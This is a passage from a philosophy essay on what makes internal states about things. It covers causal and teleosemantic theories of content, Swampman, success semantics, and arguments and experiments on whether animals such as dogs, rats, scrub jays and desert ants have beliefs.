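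On this account, the chick needs nothing like a sentence in its head. Two believers can share a belief even if they represent it in entirely different forms, which helps when comparing chicks with people. But the account also treats any two propositions that are true in exactly the same possible situations as the same proposition. Stanley points out that there is then only one mathematical truth, and everyone who knows that 0 = 0 knows it. Stalnaker had replies to this objection, but they did not convince Stanley.

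The appeal to optimal conditions makes room for error. Suppose pigeons set off N only in bad light. N still means *hawk*, and the chick that runs from a pigeon at dusk is wrong. But the theory has to define optimal conditions, and defining them as those in which the chick makes no mistakes would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds that even in perfect light, hawks cause N by way of a pattern on the retina, so requiring good conditions doesn't rule out the pattern as what N means. Nor does it explain why N should mean *hawk* instead of *hawk in good light*.

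### Can better statistics solve both problems?

The right measure of how closely N is associated with its causes might settle both questions. Suppose that over a summer, hawks pass over the yard 80 times and set off N 72 times, while pigeons pass over 400 times and set it off 28 times. N fires 100 times in all.

One proposal is that an internal state N is about whatever is most probable, given N. Given N, the probability of a hawk is 0.72, but the probability of a hawk or a pigeon is 1. The proposal therefore implies that N is about "a hawk or a pigeon", so N is not mistaken when the bird is a pigeon. Because an either-or option can never be less probable than one of its parts, the proposal can never explain how N could be in error.

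Reversing the probability, so that N is about whatever makes N most probable, rules out "hawk or pigeon" but can favor the pattern on the retina over the hawk. The probability of N is 72/80, or 0.9, given a hawk, 0.07 given a pigeon, and only 100/480, or about 0.21, given "hawk or pigeon". If the pattern occurs 104 times and N follows on 100 of them, the probability of N given the pattern is about 0.96, which is higher than its probability given a hawk. The pattern was bound to come out higher, because a hawk can set off N only by producing the pattern, and sometimes a hawk passes without producing it.

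Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, proved that the problem is general. They tested eight theories that determine content from probabilities and causal order alone, along with 240 combinations of them. Some handled error and some handled distance, but none handled both. Another measure, which squares the probabilities, passed both tests, but they saw no good reason for the squaring, and the measure failed a slightly stricter test of error. They haven't given up on the approach, but their result is a good reason to look for something besides the present statistics.

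### Twin Earth and narrow content

If a state's content depends on what normally causes it, then two identical brains in different surroundings can have different beliefs. Hilary Putnam had argued for a version of this in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ. The two look and taste the same. In 1750, when nobody on either planet could tell them apart, a man called Oscar says "water" on Earth, and his exact double says "water" on Twin Earth. Putnam held that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, though the two men are the same inside. (They can't quite be, since human bodies are mostly water, but a different substance would serve.)

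Putnam was writing about words, but Tyler Burge and others extended the argument to beliefs. The view that content depends partly on a believer's surroundings or history became known as externalism. Its best support is that these can affect whether a thought is true. If Oscar woke up on Twin Earth, pointed at a glass and thought "That's water", he would be wrong, while his double, thinking the same words about the same glass, would be right.

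In the 1980s, Fodor argued that psychology should instead use narrow content, which depends only on what is inside a person. When Oscar and his double are thirsty, both reach for the glass. Their brains are in the same state and send the same signals to their arms, so a psychologist can explain the reaching without distinguishing H₂O from XYZ. Fodor treated the narrow content they share as a rule that assigns an ordinary content to each set of surroundings, such as H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. He accepted that nobody can state a narrow content directly, because the words of any statement already refer to things in the speaker's own surroundings. He gave up the idea of narrow content in the 1990s.

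In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stephen Stich also judged that classifying beliefs by their causal role inside the head was an unpromising way to explain how people ordinarily attribute them. I think he was right, at least about attribution.

Narrow content, unlike a belief, is neither true nor false until the surroundings are specified. But Fodor had a point that it helps predict behavior. An observer who knows how Oscar's brain works can tell that he will reach for the glass, whether he is on Earth or Twin Earth.

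### The principle of humanity

Surroundings also include things that a subject has had no chance to notice. In 1973 Richard Grandy illustrated this with Paul, a guest who arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him.

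An interpreter who applies the principle of charity mechanically, making as many of Paul's beliefs true as she can, will credit him with a true belief about the man in the garden. Grandy proposed instead a principle of humanity, on which the interpreter attributes the beliefs she would have in the subject's circumstances. The glass would have fooled anyone in Paul's place, so Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him. Davidson's advice to allow errors that have a good explanation leads to much the same verdict, but Grandy's principle starts from the explanation.

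Imagining oneself in the subject's place works less well the more the subject differs from the interpreter. A woman standing in the farmyard would take the shadow for a hawk's, but she has human eyes and has read about hawks. To work out what she would believe with a chick's eyes and a chick's experience, she would already have to know how chicks classify what they see.

### What the surroundings leave undecided

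Dretske's method of separating features can help narrow down what a chick's belief is about. An experimenter could pull a plywood shape across the sun to cast a shadow without a hawk, and wait for an overcast day to see how the chick reacts to a hawk that casts no shadow. If the chick runs from the plywood and ignores the hawk, it is clearly using the shadow, but that doesn't show that its belief is *about* the shadow. Similarly, Ruth found out about the last bus from a timetable, but her belief is about the bus.

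Her belief raises a further difficulty because she already held it when she left the party, before the eleven o'clock bus had gone, so the bus's departure can't have caused it. Her other beliefs, about timetables and what they are for, connect it to the bus. An observer can't discover those beliefs by looking at the street outside.

A reliable connection with the surroundings also doesn't show that a state is a belief. A thermostat's reading follows the room's temperature at least as closely as N follows hawks. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, but allows that it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense.

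## What does the niche that shaped a system add?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and it never does one without the other. Biologists say its function is to pump because pumping kept our ancestors alive and thumping did nothing for them. In this sense, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use functions to explain what internal states are about. These theories bring in the niche that shaped the system, which no record of a state's present causes contains.

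Functions allow for error because a thing can have a function that it fails to carry out. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, explain that a trait's history determines its function, while its present structure determines whether it can perform that function. Suppose N, the firing of the chick's alarm cells, has the function of occurring when a hawk is overhead, because firing at those times saved earlier chicks. When a pigeon sets the cells off, they fail to do what selection preserved them for, and the chick is wrong, even if pigeons set them off more often than hawks do.

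### What the frog's eye detects

Much of the debate about functions has centred on frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues noted that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving, but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. To find out what the frog's eye detects, they recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while using a magnet to move small objects around the inside of an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, placed in front of the eye. They held the magnet outside the hemisphere.

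The frog's eye sent the brain signals about particular features rather than a point-by-point copy of the light. Separate groups of fibres responded to sharp edges, to the curved edges of small dark objects, to moving edges and to dimming. The fibres for curved edges did not respond to a large dark square that came in with a straight side first, but responded well if a corner led. Nor did they respond when Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. A fibre responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped responding when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

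"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" mentions the temptation to call one group of optic nerve fibres "bug perceivers", but that name goes beyond the recordings, which fit the reading *small, dark, moving thing* equally well. In a pond, a small dark thing that moves against the background is often an insect, but in the laboratory it was a disc on a magnet. Nearly every signal in the experiment was therefore false if the signals mean *bug*, and true if they mean *small, dark, moving thing*. The second reading is philosophers' shorthand, since the fibres also keep firing when an object moves into view and stops.

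### Three readings of one snap

Suppose a frog snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it, and call the brain signal that triggers the snap F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out three theories that differ on whether the frog has made a mistake.

Ruth Millikan (1984) treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the other beavers, which dive for cover, are the consumers. The slap means danger, because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. Inside the frog, the visual system produces F and the machinery that moves the tongue consumes it. To find the content of F, Millikan first asks what that machinery did for earlier frogs that led selection to preserve it, which was to feed them. She then asks what had to be in front of the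 frog, when F occurred, for the snap to feed it. It had to be food, so F means that there is frog food here, and the frog that snaps at the pellet is wrong. This also deals with the distality problem, because the food itself, not the pattern it made on the retina, fed earlier frogs.

Karen Neander starts from the producer, the visual system, and asks what selection preserved it for responding to. Her answer is an object's appearance rather than its nutritional value, because a frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value and selection cannot preserve an ability that no frog had. F therefore means that there is something small, dark and moving. The pellet fits that description, so the frog is right, even though the pellet doesn't feed it. Neander needs a further rule to exclude the light that reaches the eye, which also causes F. Her rule is that the visual system responds to the light as a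 means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so F is about the object. Frogs can still be wrong on this theory, as when frogs with a damaged thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He saw a difficulty in certain ocean bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's field and guide them down into sediment where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske's first solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that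 its state couldn't be about a fixed list of nearer causes. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature's list is eventually complete.

By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, but he still held that only learning gives a state the kind of content that can explain behaviour. If the frog's snap is innate, then whatever F means, its meaning doesn't explain why this frog snapped at the pellet. Suppose instead that the frog learned to snap when young, because F indicated food and snapping brought a reward. F would then mean food, the snap at the pellet would be a mistake, and F's content would help to explain it. But Dretske's definition of indication requires a probability of 1. As an earlier version of the encyclopedia's article points out, this means that during the learning period the state must never occur without what it is coming to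 indicate. A single pellet among the flies would have stopped F from indicating food.

### Food or small dark things?

Paul Pietroski made up a story in 1992 to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. In it, a mutation gives some members of a colour-blind species, the kimu, a brain state, B, that red things cause. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection preserves the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf here, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will run into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepted this result and replied that a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise, she argued, no animal could represent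 food as food, since animals cannot see that something is nutritious.

Critics also complained that Millikan's method makes contents too specific. Eating a diseased fly, or one with a crow standing next to it, did earlier frogs no good, so they argued that F ought to mean *healthy food with no crow nearby*. Millikan answered that the visual system could have the function of signalling all that only if something reaching the eye carried information about disease and crows, and nothing does. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the producer of the signal again, and Neander can ask why the eye's inability to detect nutrition doesn't exclude *food* in the same way. Millikan's best reply is that a dark moving speck is at least decent evidence of food.

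Garson and Papineau point out that the two sides agree about what selection preserved and why. They disagree about which part of that history counts as content. Neander's description is plainly better for predicting what a frog will do when a pellet rolls past it, and she defended it as the one that suits the science of vision. Millikan's explains why there are frogs that snap at all. An observer who reports both leaves out nothing about the frog, so it seems harmless here if there is no single right choice between them. It would matter more with a person, for whom mistaking a pellet for food and correctly seeing a small dark thing are different thoughts.

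None of this makes F a belief. Tyler Burge has objected that teleosemantics finds representations in plants and bacteria, where they add nothing to the biological explanation. Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that bacteria have representations. Peter Schulte would restrict sensory representation to systems with constancy mechanisms, which keep track of an object's size or colour as the distance or the light changes. In any case, F does not combine with different desires to produce different actions, as beliefs do.

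### Success semantics

Frank Ramsey, in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore, considered a chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and no longer eats it. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars to be poisonous. Ramsey suggested that what relates its behaviour to poison is that the behaviour is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars really are poisonous. If they are, the chicken avoids being ill, and if they aren't, it has given up a meal for nothing. Ramsey then left the chicken and spent the rest of his paper on beliefs that people express in words. J. T. Whyte and David Papineau later developed the idea into a general account, known as success semantics:

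a belief has the content *p* if *p* is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them

Take Ruth, who left the party at twenty to eleven because she wanted to get home. Her leaving succeeds if there is a bus at eleven and the stop is where she thinks it is. One action therefore gives the condition for a whole set of beliefs. Papineau's solution is to compare different sets that contain the same belief. On another night Ruth may have the same belief about the bus but walk to a different stop, or use the belief to advise a friend. The content of the belief about the bus is the condition that all these actions share. The comparison also has to include actions that require precision, because her early exit would work for several departure times.

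A harder problem is that true beliefs don't guarantee success. The bus might break down, and Ruth has no beliefs about the state of its gearbox. It would be absurd to include a working gearbox in the content of her belief, but without it the condition doesn't guarantee that she gets home. Philosophers have proposed solutions, but none is generally accepted.

The account also takes desires for granted, which would make it circular if we could identify desires only through beliefs. Papineau therefore starts with desires, and says that a desire is for whatever effect led selection or learning to favour it. This works for desires for food and water, but less easily for a desire for sunny weather, which has never caused sunny weather. Papineau can say that such desires are made up of concepts that got their content in simpler beliefs and desires, but he would then need to explain how the concepts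 combine.

### A man with no history

In 1987 Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical duplicate of him. Swampman, as he called it, talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the two apart. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the standard versions of teleosemantics his parts have no functions and his brain states are about nothing. He has no beliefs. Most people find this very hard to accept. (It follows from Davidson's own theory too, since Swampman's states have no history of causes.)

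Some defenders try to weaken the intuition. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that by chance assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, with a needle on the dashboard that doesn't move when the level in the tank changes. Nobody designed the needle to measure fuel, so there is nothing it is failing to do, and our inclination to call it a broken fuel gauge is a mistake. Perhaps we are making the same mistake about Swampman. One difficulty is that Swampman, unlike the car, may well be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content.

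Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions can't settle the matter. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, without knowing that this was impossible. If content depends by nature on history, a Swampman with beliefs is impossible too. Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics describes what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that anyone who admits Swampman could have beliefs has given up on explaining what belief consists in.

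Another response to Swampman is to change the theory of functions. Bence Nanay counts something as a function if it would contribute to an organism's fitness, even if it never has, so on his view Swampman has functions from the start. Nicholas Shea still bases functions on history but includes the individual's own survival in that history, so Swampman could acquire contents once his internal states had helped keep him alive for a while. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's account as a useful answer to the problem.

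Shea's answer looks like the best of these, because it keeps the explanation of error and doesn't leave Swampman without beliefs forever. But anyone who met Swampman in his first minute could correctly predict what he would do by treating him as Davidson. This counts heavily against the claim that a system must have a history before it can believe anything, though it doesn't justify ignoring the history of a system that has one.

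### False beliefs that pay

Beliefs that are false but helpful seem to be counterexamples to the view that content depends on what helped in the past. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, answers two versions of this objection. The first concerns vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Suppose that only one eagle call in fifty is correct and that clouds and aeroplanes cause the rest. If the call meant whatever most probably caused it, it would mean *cloud* or *aeroplane*. Papineau says that it still means *eagle*, because looking up has only ever helped a monkey when there was an eagle. The other 49 glances achieve nothing, but looking up at every call is still worthwhile because it helps the monkey avoid being eaten. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, although almost none of them do.

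The other version involves luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream, not knowing it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. Its false belief that the stream has water has led it to water, but that particular belief hasn't done its job, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Papineau compares this to a case where an insect's markings, whose function is to hide it, save it by delighting a child, whose laughter frightens off a bird.

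Neither answer covers beliefs that are regularly useful because they are false. Suppose that sick people who overrate their chances recover more often, and that selection has therefore favoured overrating them. Success semantics assigns this belief a sensible content if we consider only the actions it guides. A patient who books a holiday for next month will succeed in taking it only if he recovers, so his belief is that he will recover. A theory that counted every benefit of the belief, including its effect on his health, would get the content wrong. Selection alone doesn't separate the benefits of acting on a belief from the benefits of merely having it, so the defender has to find another way to do so.

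### Concepts too new for evolution

No ancestor of ours gained anything by recognising a microwave oven, so natural selection alone seems unable to explain how we represent one. Most defenders of selection-based theories reply that there are other kinds of selection. Garson and Papineau describe a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that starts the rat feeding. The rat gets food when it tries a red thing but not when it tries a blue one, so the connection from the red neuron survives and the other disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, because it survived by causing feeding. Its activity represents something edible on Millikan's theory, or something red on Neander's, and either way the rat has a representation that no earlier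 rat needed.

Justine Kingsbury objected that selection requires reproduction, and connections between neurons don't have offspring. Garson replies in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that it is enough for a thing to last longer than its rivals in a population because of what it does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models, with training replacing evolution.

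Millikan's own solution doesn't require each new state to have competed with anything. An octopus has mechanisms that selection preserved for matching its skin to its surroundings. When it settles on a seabed unlike any an octopus has seen, the pattern it produces still has the function of hiding it there, because the pattern's function derives from that of the mechanisms. Similarly, a mechanism for learning faces can give someone a state whose function is to recognise one particular neighbour. Roloff defends this approach against Garson and Papineau in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.

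These replies are convincing for ovens and neighbours, which people learn about by dealing with them, but less so for democracy or quarks. Quarks are in everything, so no creature could have gained by responding only to places that contain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most serious objection to teleosemantics, but adds that no rival theory has yet explained thoughts about such things either.

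### The same snap in two ponds

Two ponds could contain frogs that look and behave exactly alike but have different histories. In the first pond, snapping at small dark moving things fed the frogs' ancestors. In the second, the ancestors lived on other food, and snapping helped them by killing biting flies that carried a fatal disease. On Millikan's theory, F means *food* in the first pond and *biting fly* in the second. If a frog in each pond snaps at a harmless, nourishing beetle, the first frog is right and the second is wrong. On Neander's theory both are right, because in both ponds the same look triggers F and selection preserved the response to that look. She would assign different contents only if selection had preserved the two visual systems for responding to different features.

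A frog moved from one pond to the other would snap as before. A biologist could learn everything about what makes the frog snap, but on Millikan's theory she would still need to know where its ancestors lived before she could say whether it was wrong about the beetle.

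## How are beliefs attributed to animals that cannot speak?

Dogs seem better candidates for having beliefs than frogs, since the signal that makes a frog snap leads only to snapping. A dog called Fido, who has watched his owner bury a bone in the yard, may dig for it, scratch at the door until someone lets him out, or stay indoors because a bigger dog is outside. People naturally explain all of this by saying that Fido believes there is a bone in the yard. Davidson and Stich each gave a well-known argument against taking that explanation at face value.

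### Davidson on the concept of belief

In papers from 1975 and 1982, Davidson argued that only creatures with language have beliefs, partly because what a belief is about depends on many related beliefs. He asked whether the ancients who thought the earth was flat were really thinking about the earth, if they didn't know that it is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star. A dog that chases a cat up a tree knows far less about trees than the ancients knew about the earth, so on this argument it is even less clear that the dog has beliefs about the tree.

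Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument, which has three premises:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes, such as desires or hopes, has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

The second premise sounds odd, because Fido seems able to believe something about a bone without having a theory of belief. But Davidson thought that no creature can take something to be true without grasping that it could be wrong. He regarded surprise as the sign of this grasp. A man who reaches into his pocket for a coin and finds nothing is surprised, in Davidson's sense, because he realises that his belief was false. Davidson connected this grasp to language because he held that a creature gets the idea of a truth independent of its own opinion only by sharing a world with another creature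 and communicating about it.

Roskies replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes all the premises true. Suppose it means understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Psychologists test this by moving a toy while its owner is out of the room and asking a child where the owner will look for it. Most children get this right only at about four, but a two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has beliefs already. Some researchers think that infants pass versions of the test that don't use words. If they do, the concept doesn't require language. (Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the infant results.)

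Having the concept may instead require only grasping that things might not be as one took them to be. In 1992 Karen Wynn put one toy behind a screen, then another, while five-month-old babies watched. When she lowered the screen, the babies looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Andrews and Radenovic report in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief* that rhesus monkeys did the same with aubergines. Neither babies of that age nor monkeys have language.

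Roskies also considers an intermediate meaning, on which a believer must be able to attribute mental states to others. Low-ranking chimpanzees will go for food when a dominant male can't see it and hold back when he can, so they seem to keep track of what he sees. She concedes that nobody has compelling evidence of an animal attributing *beliefs* to another, but she finds no argument in Davidson that a believer must be able to do this.

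Davidson could object that looking longer is not enough to count as surprise, since a baby's brain might register a mismatch and correct its expectation without the baby thinking about the expectation. That is a fair objection to the experiments, but if surprise requires thinking about one's expectations, it is harder to see why every believer should be capable of it. Roskies points out that a creature presumably has to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs. Davidson did not show that the two abilities arrive together, as he needed to.

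### Stich and the dog's bone

The buried bone example comes from *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich 1979). Stich thought there was a good case on each side. In favour of animal belief, a dog's perceptions seem to produce states that combine with its desires to make it act, much as ours do. If psychologists could explain dogs' behaviour without mentioning beliefs, it would be remarkable if they could not extend the explanation to people.

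The case against attributing beliefs to animals is that we can't say what an animal such as Fido, a dog, believes. Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and he would accept a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya. We would not say that a person this ignorant about bones had the concept of a bone.

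David Armstrong suggested that when we say a dog, Fido, believes "there is a bone in the yard", we identify only what his belief is about, and that animal psychologists might discover its exact content after generations of work. Stich imagined that they had finished and had a long list of shapes, textures and chemical properties. Fido would treat something as a bone exactly when it had the properties on the list. But it would be absurd to report that Fido believes an object with those properties is in front of him, because only someone who knew organic chemistry could believe that. Stich concluded that more research on dogs would not help. We state what someone believes by finding a sentence of our own that fits, and he thought this works only when the believer's other beliefs are largely like ours.

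Stich answered the question of whether animals have beliefs by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." In his view, our ordinary concept of belief combines a role in producing behaviour with a content that we can state. The states of the people around us have both, but a dog's states have only the role, and nothing in the concept settles which matters more. If we count the dog's states as beliefs, we cannot say when they are true. Refusing to count them would make having beliefs depend on how closely a creature resembles us, which is no basis for a science of behaviour.

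Andrews and Radenovic think Stich set the standard for having a concept too high. A child who recognises the chicken bones on her plate, and knows that she once broke a bone in her leg, has the concept of a bone even if she can't say what bones are for. They also think experiments can reveal more than he allowed. Irene Pepperberg trained a grey parrot, Alex, to sort objects by colour, shape and material. When she showed him a red block and a red key and asked what was the same, he answered "color".

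Alex had learned words, but Colin Allen proposed a test for concepts that doesn't require any. An animal has the concept of a nut, for example, if it can tell some nuts from other things, can detect some of its own mistakes, and gets better at telling the two apart as a result. This test can identify mistakes that Stich's list of properties can't. If Fido gnaws the soya-coated bone, then abandons it and ignores such things from then on, he has treated his first response as a mistake. In that case he had confused the soya-coated bone with a bone, although it had every property on the list.

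Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, add that attributions to people are approximate too. A boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. This explains the tears even if Davy doesn't know that his teacher is Mexican. No two people have exactly the same background beliefs, so if an exact match were necessary, nobody could attribute a belief to anyone. Stich asked only for broad similarity, but he didn't say how to tell how much is enough. A reasonable test is whether the attribution helps to predict what the dog will do next.

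### States that are more or less like beliefs

Starzak and Newen also argue that we can find out whether an animal has beliefs before we know what those beliefs are, by looking at the range of things it does with a piece of information. Piping plovers nest on the ground, and when a predator approaches on foot, they pretend to have a broken wing and lead it away. Plovers can learn that a particular person is harmless, but this changes only what sets off the display. Once a bird near its nest has classified someone as a threat, the display is its only response.

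They propose that an animal's states are like beliefs to the extent that they meet three conditions:

- They carry information without being tied to one motive or action, so they can combine with different desires and with other information.
- They have parts that the animal can recombine, such as an object and its properties.
- The animal responds to new information, groups it with what it already has about the same thing, and revises its states accordingly.

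How closely a state resembles a belief in this sense is different from how high its credence is. Some of an animal's states can also be more like beliefs than others. A vervet monkey's recognition of an eagle leads almost directly to one kind of escape, but the same monkey has many uses for what it knows about the relationships in its group. Rats do well on all three conditions. They can learn that ordinary food in one arm of a maze in the morning means chocolate in another arm at midday, and they adjust when the experimenters reorganise the maze.

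Andrews and Radenovic doubt that beliefs are internal representations, and prefer an account based on dispositions, like Marcus's. Fido's belief about the bone might then consist in digging when he is hungry, salivating as he digs, and being surprised if he finds nothing. Other species will show the same belief differently. Andrews and Radenovic therefore want researchers to observe animals in their own social and ecological environment, and to design experiments only once they know what is normal there.

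Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, warn against relying on natural behaviour as evidence of belief. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so even behaviour that involves no beliefs will look sensible there. To tell whether beliefs are involved, an experimenter has to put the animal where its actions no longer have their usual results. Field observation is still useful for choosing a change that the animal might notice.

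### Rats that no longer want the food

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if the action passes two tests. The action should change when it stops bringing about its outcome, which tests for a belief about what the action does. It should also change when the animal stops wanting the outcome.

*Investigating habits* describes how Christopher Adams carried out the test of desire in the early 1980s. He trained rats to press a lever for pellets, then gave them the pellets with lithium chloride, which made them feel sick, until they had an aversion to the pellets. He then put them back with the lever, which no longer delivered pellets. Those that had earned only 100 pellets in training pressed less than rats without the aversion, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing.

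Withholding the pellets in the final stage was essential because the rats could otherwise have learned on the spot that the lever now brought something disgusting. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are disgusting. The simpler explanation was habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers pressing because pressing paid off in the past. A habit would have continued despite the aversion, as it apparently did in the rats with more training. Observers could not have told from the pressing during training which rats were acting out of habit.

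A rat that feels ill or full might press a lever less just because it is less active. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a version of the experiment that researchers use to rule this out. One lever brings pellets and another brings sugar solution. Researchers let the rat eat or drink its fill of one, then offer both levers without any reward. Rats typically press less on the lever for the food they have just had plenty of.

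To test for belief, experimenters keep the food just as attractive but start delivering it whether or not the rat presses. Rats then press less, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. This test and the test that changes the food's value can each mislead when used alone. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats that had received the drug MK-801 still responded to a change in the food's value but seemed insensitive to whether pressing produced it. They may have kept pressing only because they were attracted to things associated with food.

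Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that fails the test of belief. A lit spot had always signalled food, and the pigeon had come to peck at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died away, so the food came back, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that chicks that kept running after a retreating food bowl might believe that running works, even if it succeeded only 30% of the time. But the pigeon started pecking again after it had got food by *not* pecking, which makes no sense if it pecked because it believed that pecking brought food.

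The pigeon might still have believed that the light meant food. The two tests concern only beliefs about what an action achieves, and Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could identify other beliefs in an animal if those beliefs don't make sense of its behaviour. They also admit that the tests can miss real beliefs and desires. Switching rats from hunger to thirst affected how they worked for sugar solution only if they had previously tasted it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would have concluded that the rats were not acting on a desire.

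Lever pressing has an advantage over natural behaviour because rats don't inherit a routine for it. But the experiment also depends on the rat's niche. Rats eat many kinds of food and quickly learn to avoid anything that has made them ill, which is why Adams could change what they wanted.

### What scrub jays remember

Scrub jays hide food and return for it later. Since some of it rots, a jay does better if it keeps track of what it hid, where, and how long ago. In 1998 Clayton and Dickinson tested whether jays do this. Each jay hid wax worms, its favourite food, on one side of a sand tray and peanuts on the other. It hid the second food 120 hours after the first and searched the tray four hours later. By then the worms had been in the sand for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food the jay hid first.

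One group of jays had learned from earlier trials that worms are rotten after 124 hours. Another group had always found fresh worms, because the experimenters replaced the old ones. For the final test, the experimenters removed all the food and put in clean sand. When the worms should have been four hours old, both groups searched for worms first. When they should have been 124 hours old, the jays that had learned about rotting searched for peanuts, while the other group still searched for worms.

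The jays could not have been following a smell, because the trays were empty. They were not simply forgetting worms faster than peanuts, or born with a preference for peanuts after a long delay, since either would have affected both groups. In 2003 Clayton, Dickinson and Kara Yu found evidence against another explanation, that jays learn a rule to avoid worm sites once their memory of them reaches a certain age. They gave jays new information about how fast crickets decay *after* the birds had hidden some, and the jays reversed their preferences when they came to search. The jays had combined a memory of where the crickets were with something they learned later, much as Adams's rats combined the lever with the sickness.

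This comes close to a belief that there are worms on the left and that they will be bad by now. It also supports Andrews and Radenovic, because only someone who knew how jays live would have thought to test their memory with rotting worms. Starzak and Newen are more cautious and would call memories of this kind belief-like, because they might guide only one type of behaviour.

### Ants on stilts

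*Cataglyphis* ants forage over bare salt pans and then walk straight back to the nest. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports trips of up to 1,200 metres. The ants have few landmarks to follow, so they have to keep track of direction and distance as they go. They get the direction mainly from the sun and from patterns of polarised light in the sky. In *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, Sommer and Wehner (2004) studied their sense of distance by letting ants walk along a channel from the nest to a feeder, catching them there, and releasing them in a parallel channel. The spot where a released ant starts to search shows how far away it took the nest to be.

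Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, suspected that the ants were in effect counting their steps. They caught ants at the feeder and either glued stilts to their legs or cut the legs short. Normal ants searched for the nest after about 10 metres. Sohn, in *Ants on Stilts*, reports that ants with shortened legs began after 6 metres and ants on stilts after 15. If an ant takes as many steps home as it took on the way out, then

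distance walked home = distance walked out × (new step length / old step length)

so 15 metres is what we would expect from steps half as long again as normal. After a few days the altered ants judged the distance correctly. Sohn describes them as resetting their pedometers, but an ant that walks both ways on the same stilts would be right without resetting anything.

*Walking on inclines* rules out the alternative that ants measure distance by effort, because ants carrying heavy loads home still judge the distance correctly. It also gives only a small role to the sight of the ground moving past beneath the ant. *Two distance memories in desert ants* revises the second point by treating this visual measure as a second mechanism alongside the step counter. The stilts experiment showed that ants have one internal mechanism for measuring distance, but not that it is the only one.

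An ant on stilts that searches for its nest in an empty stretch of channel has made a mistake, and we can measure the error in metres. It is less clear whether the ant's internal state is about metres or steps. Millikan's theory supports metres, because earlier ants got home by covering the right distance. The state is also less like a belief than a jay's memory is, because in these experiments it is used only to bring the ant home, and the ant keeps relying on it after circumstances have made it wrong.

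### Thoughts that no sentence expresses

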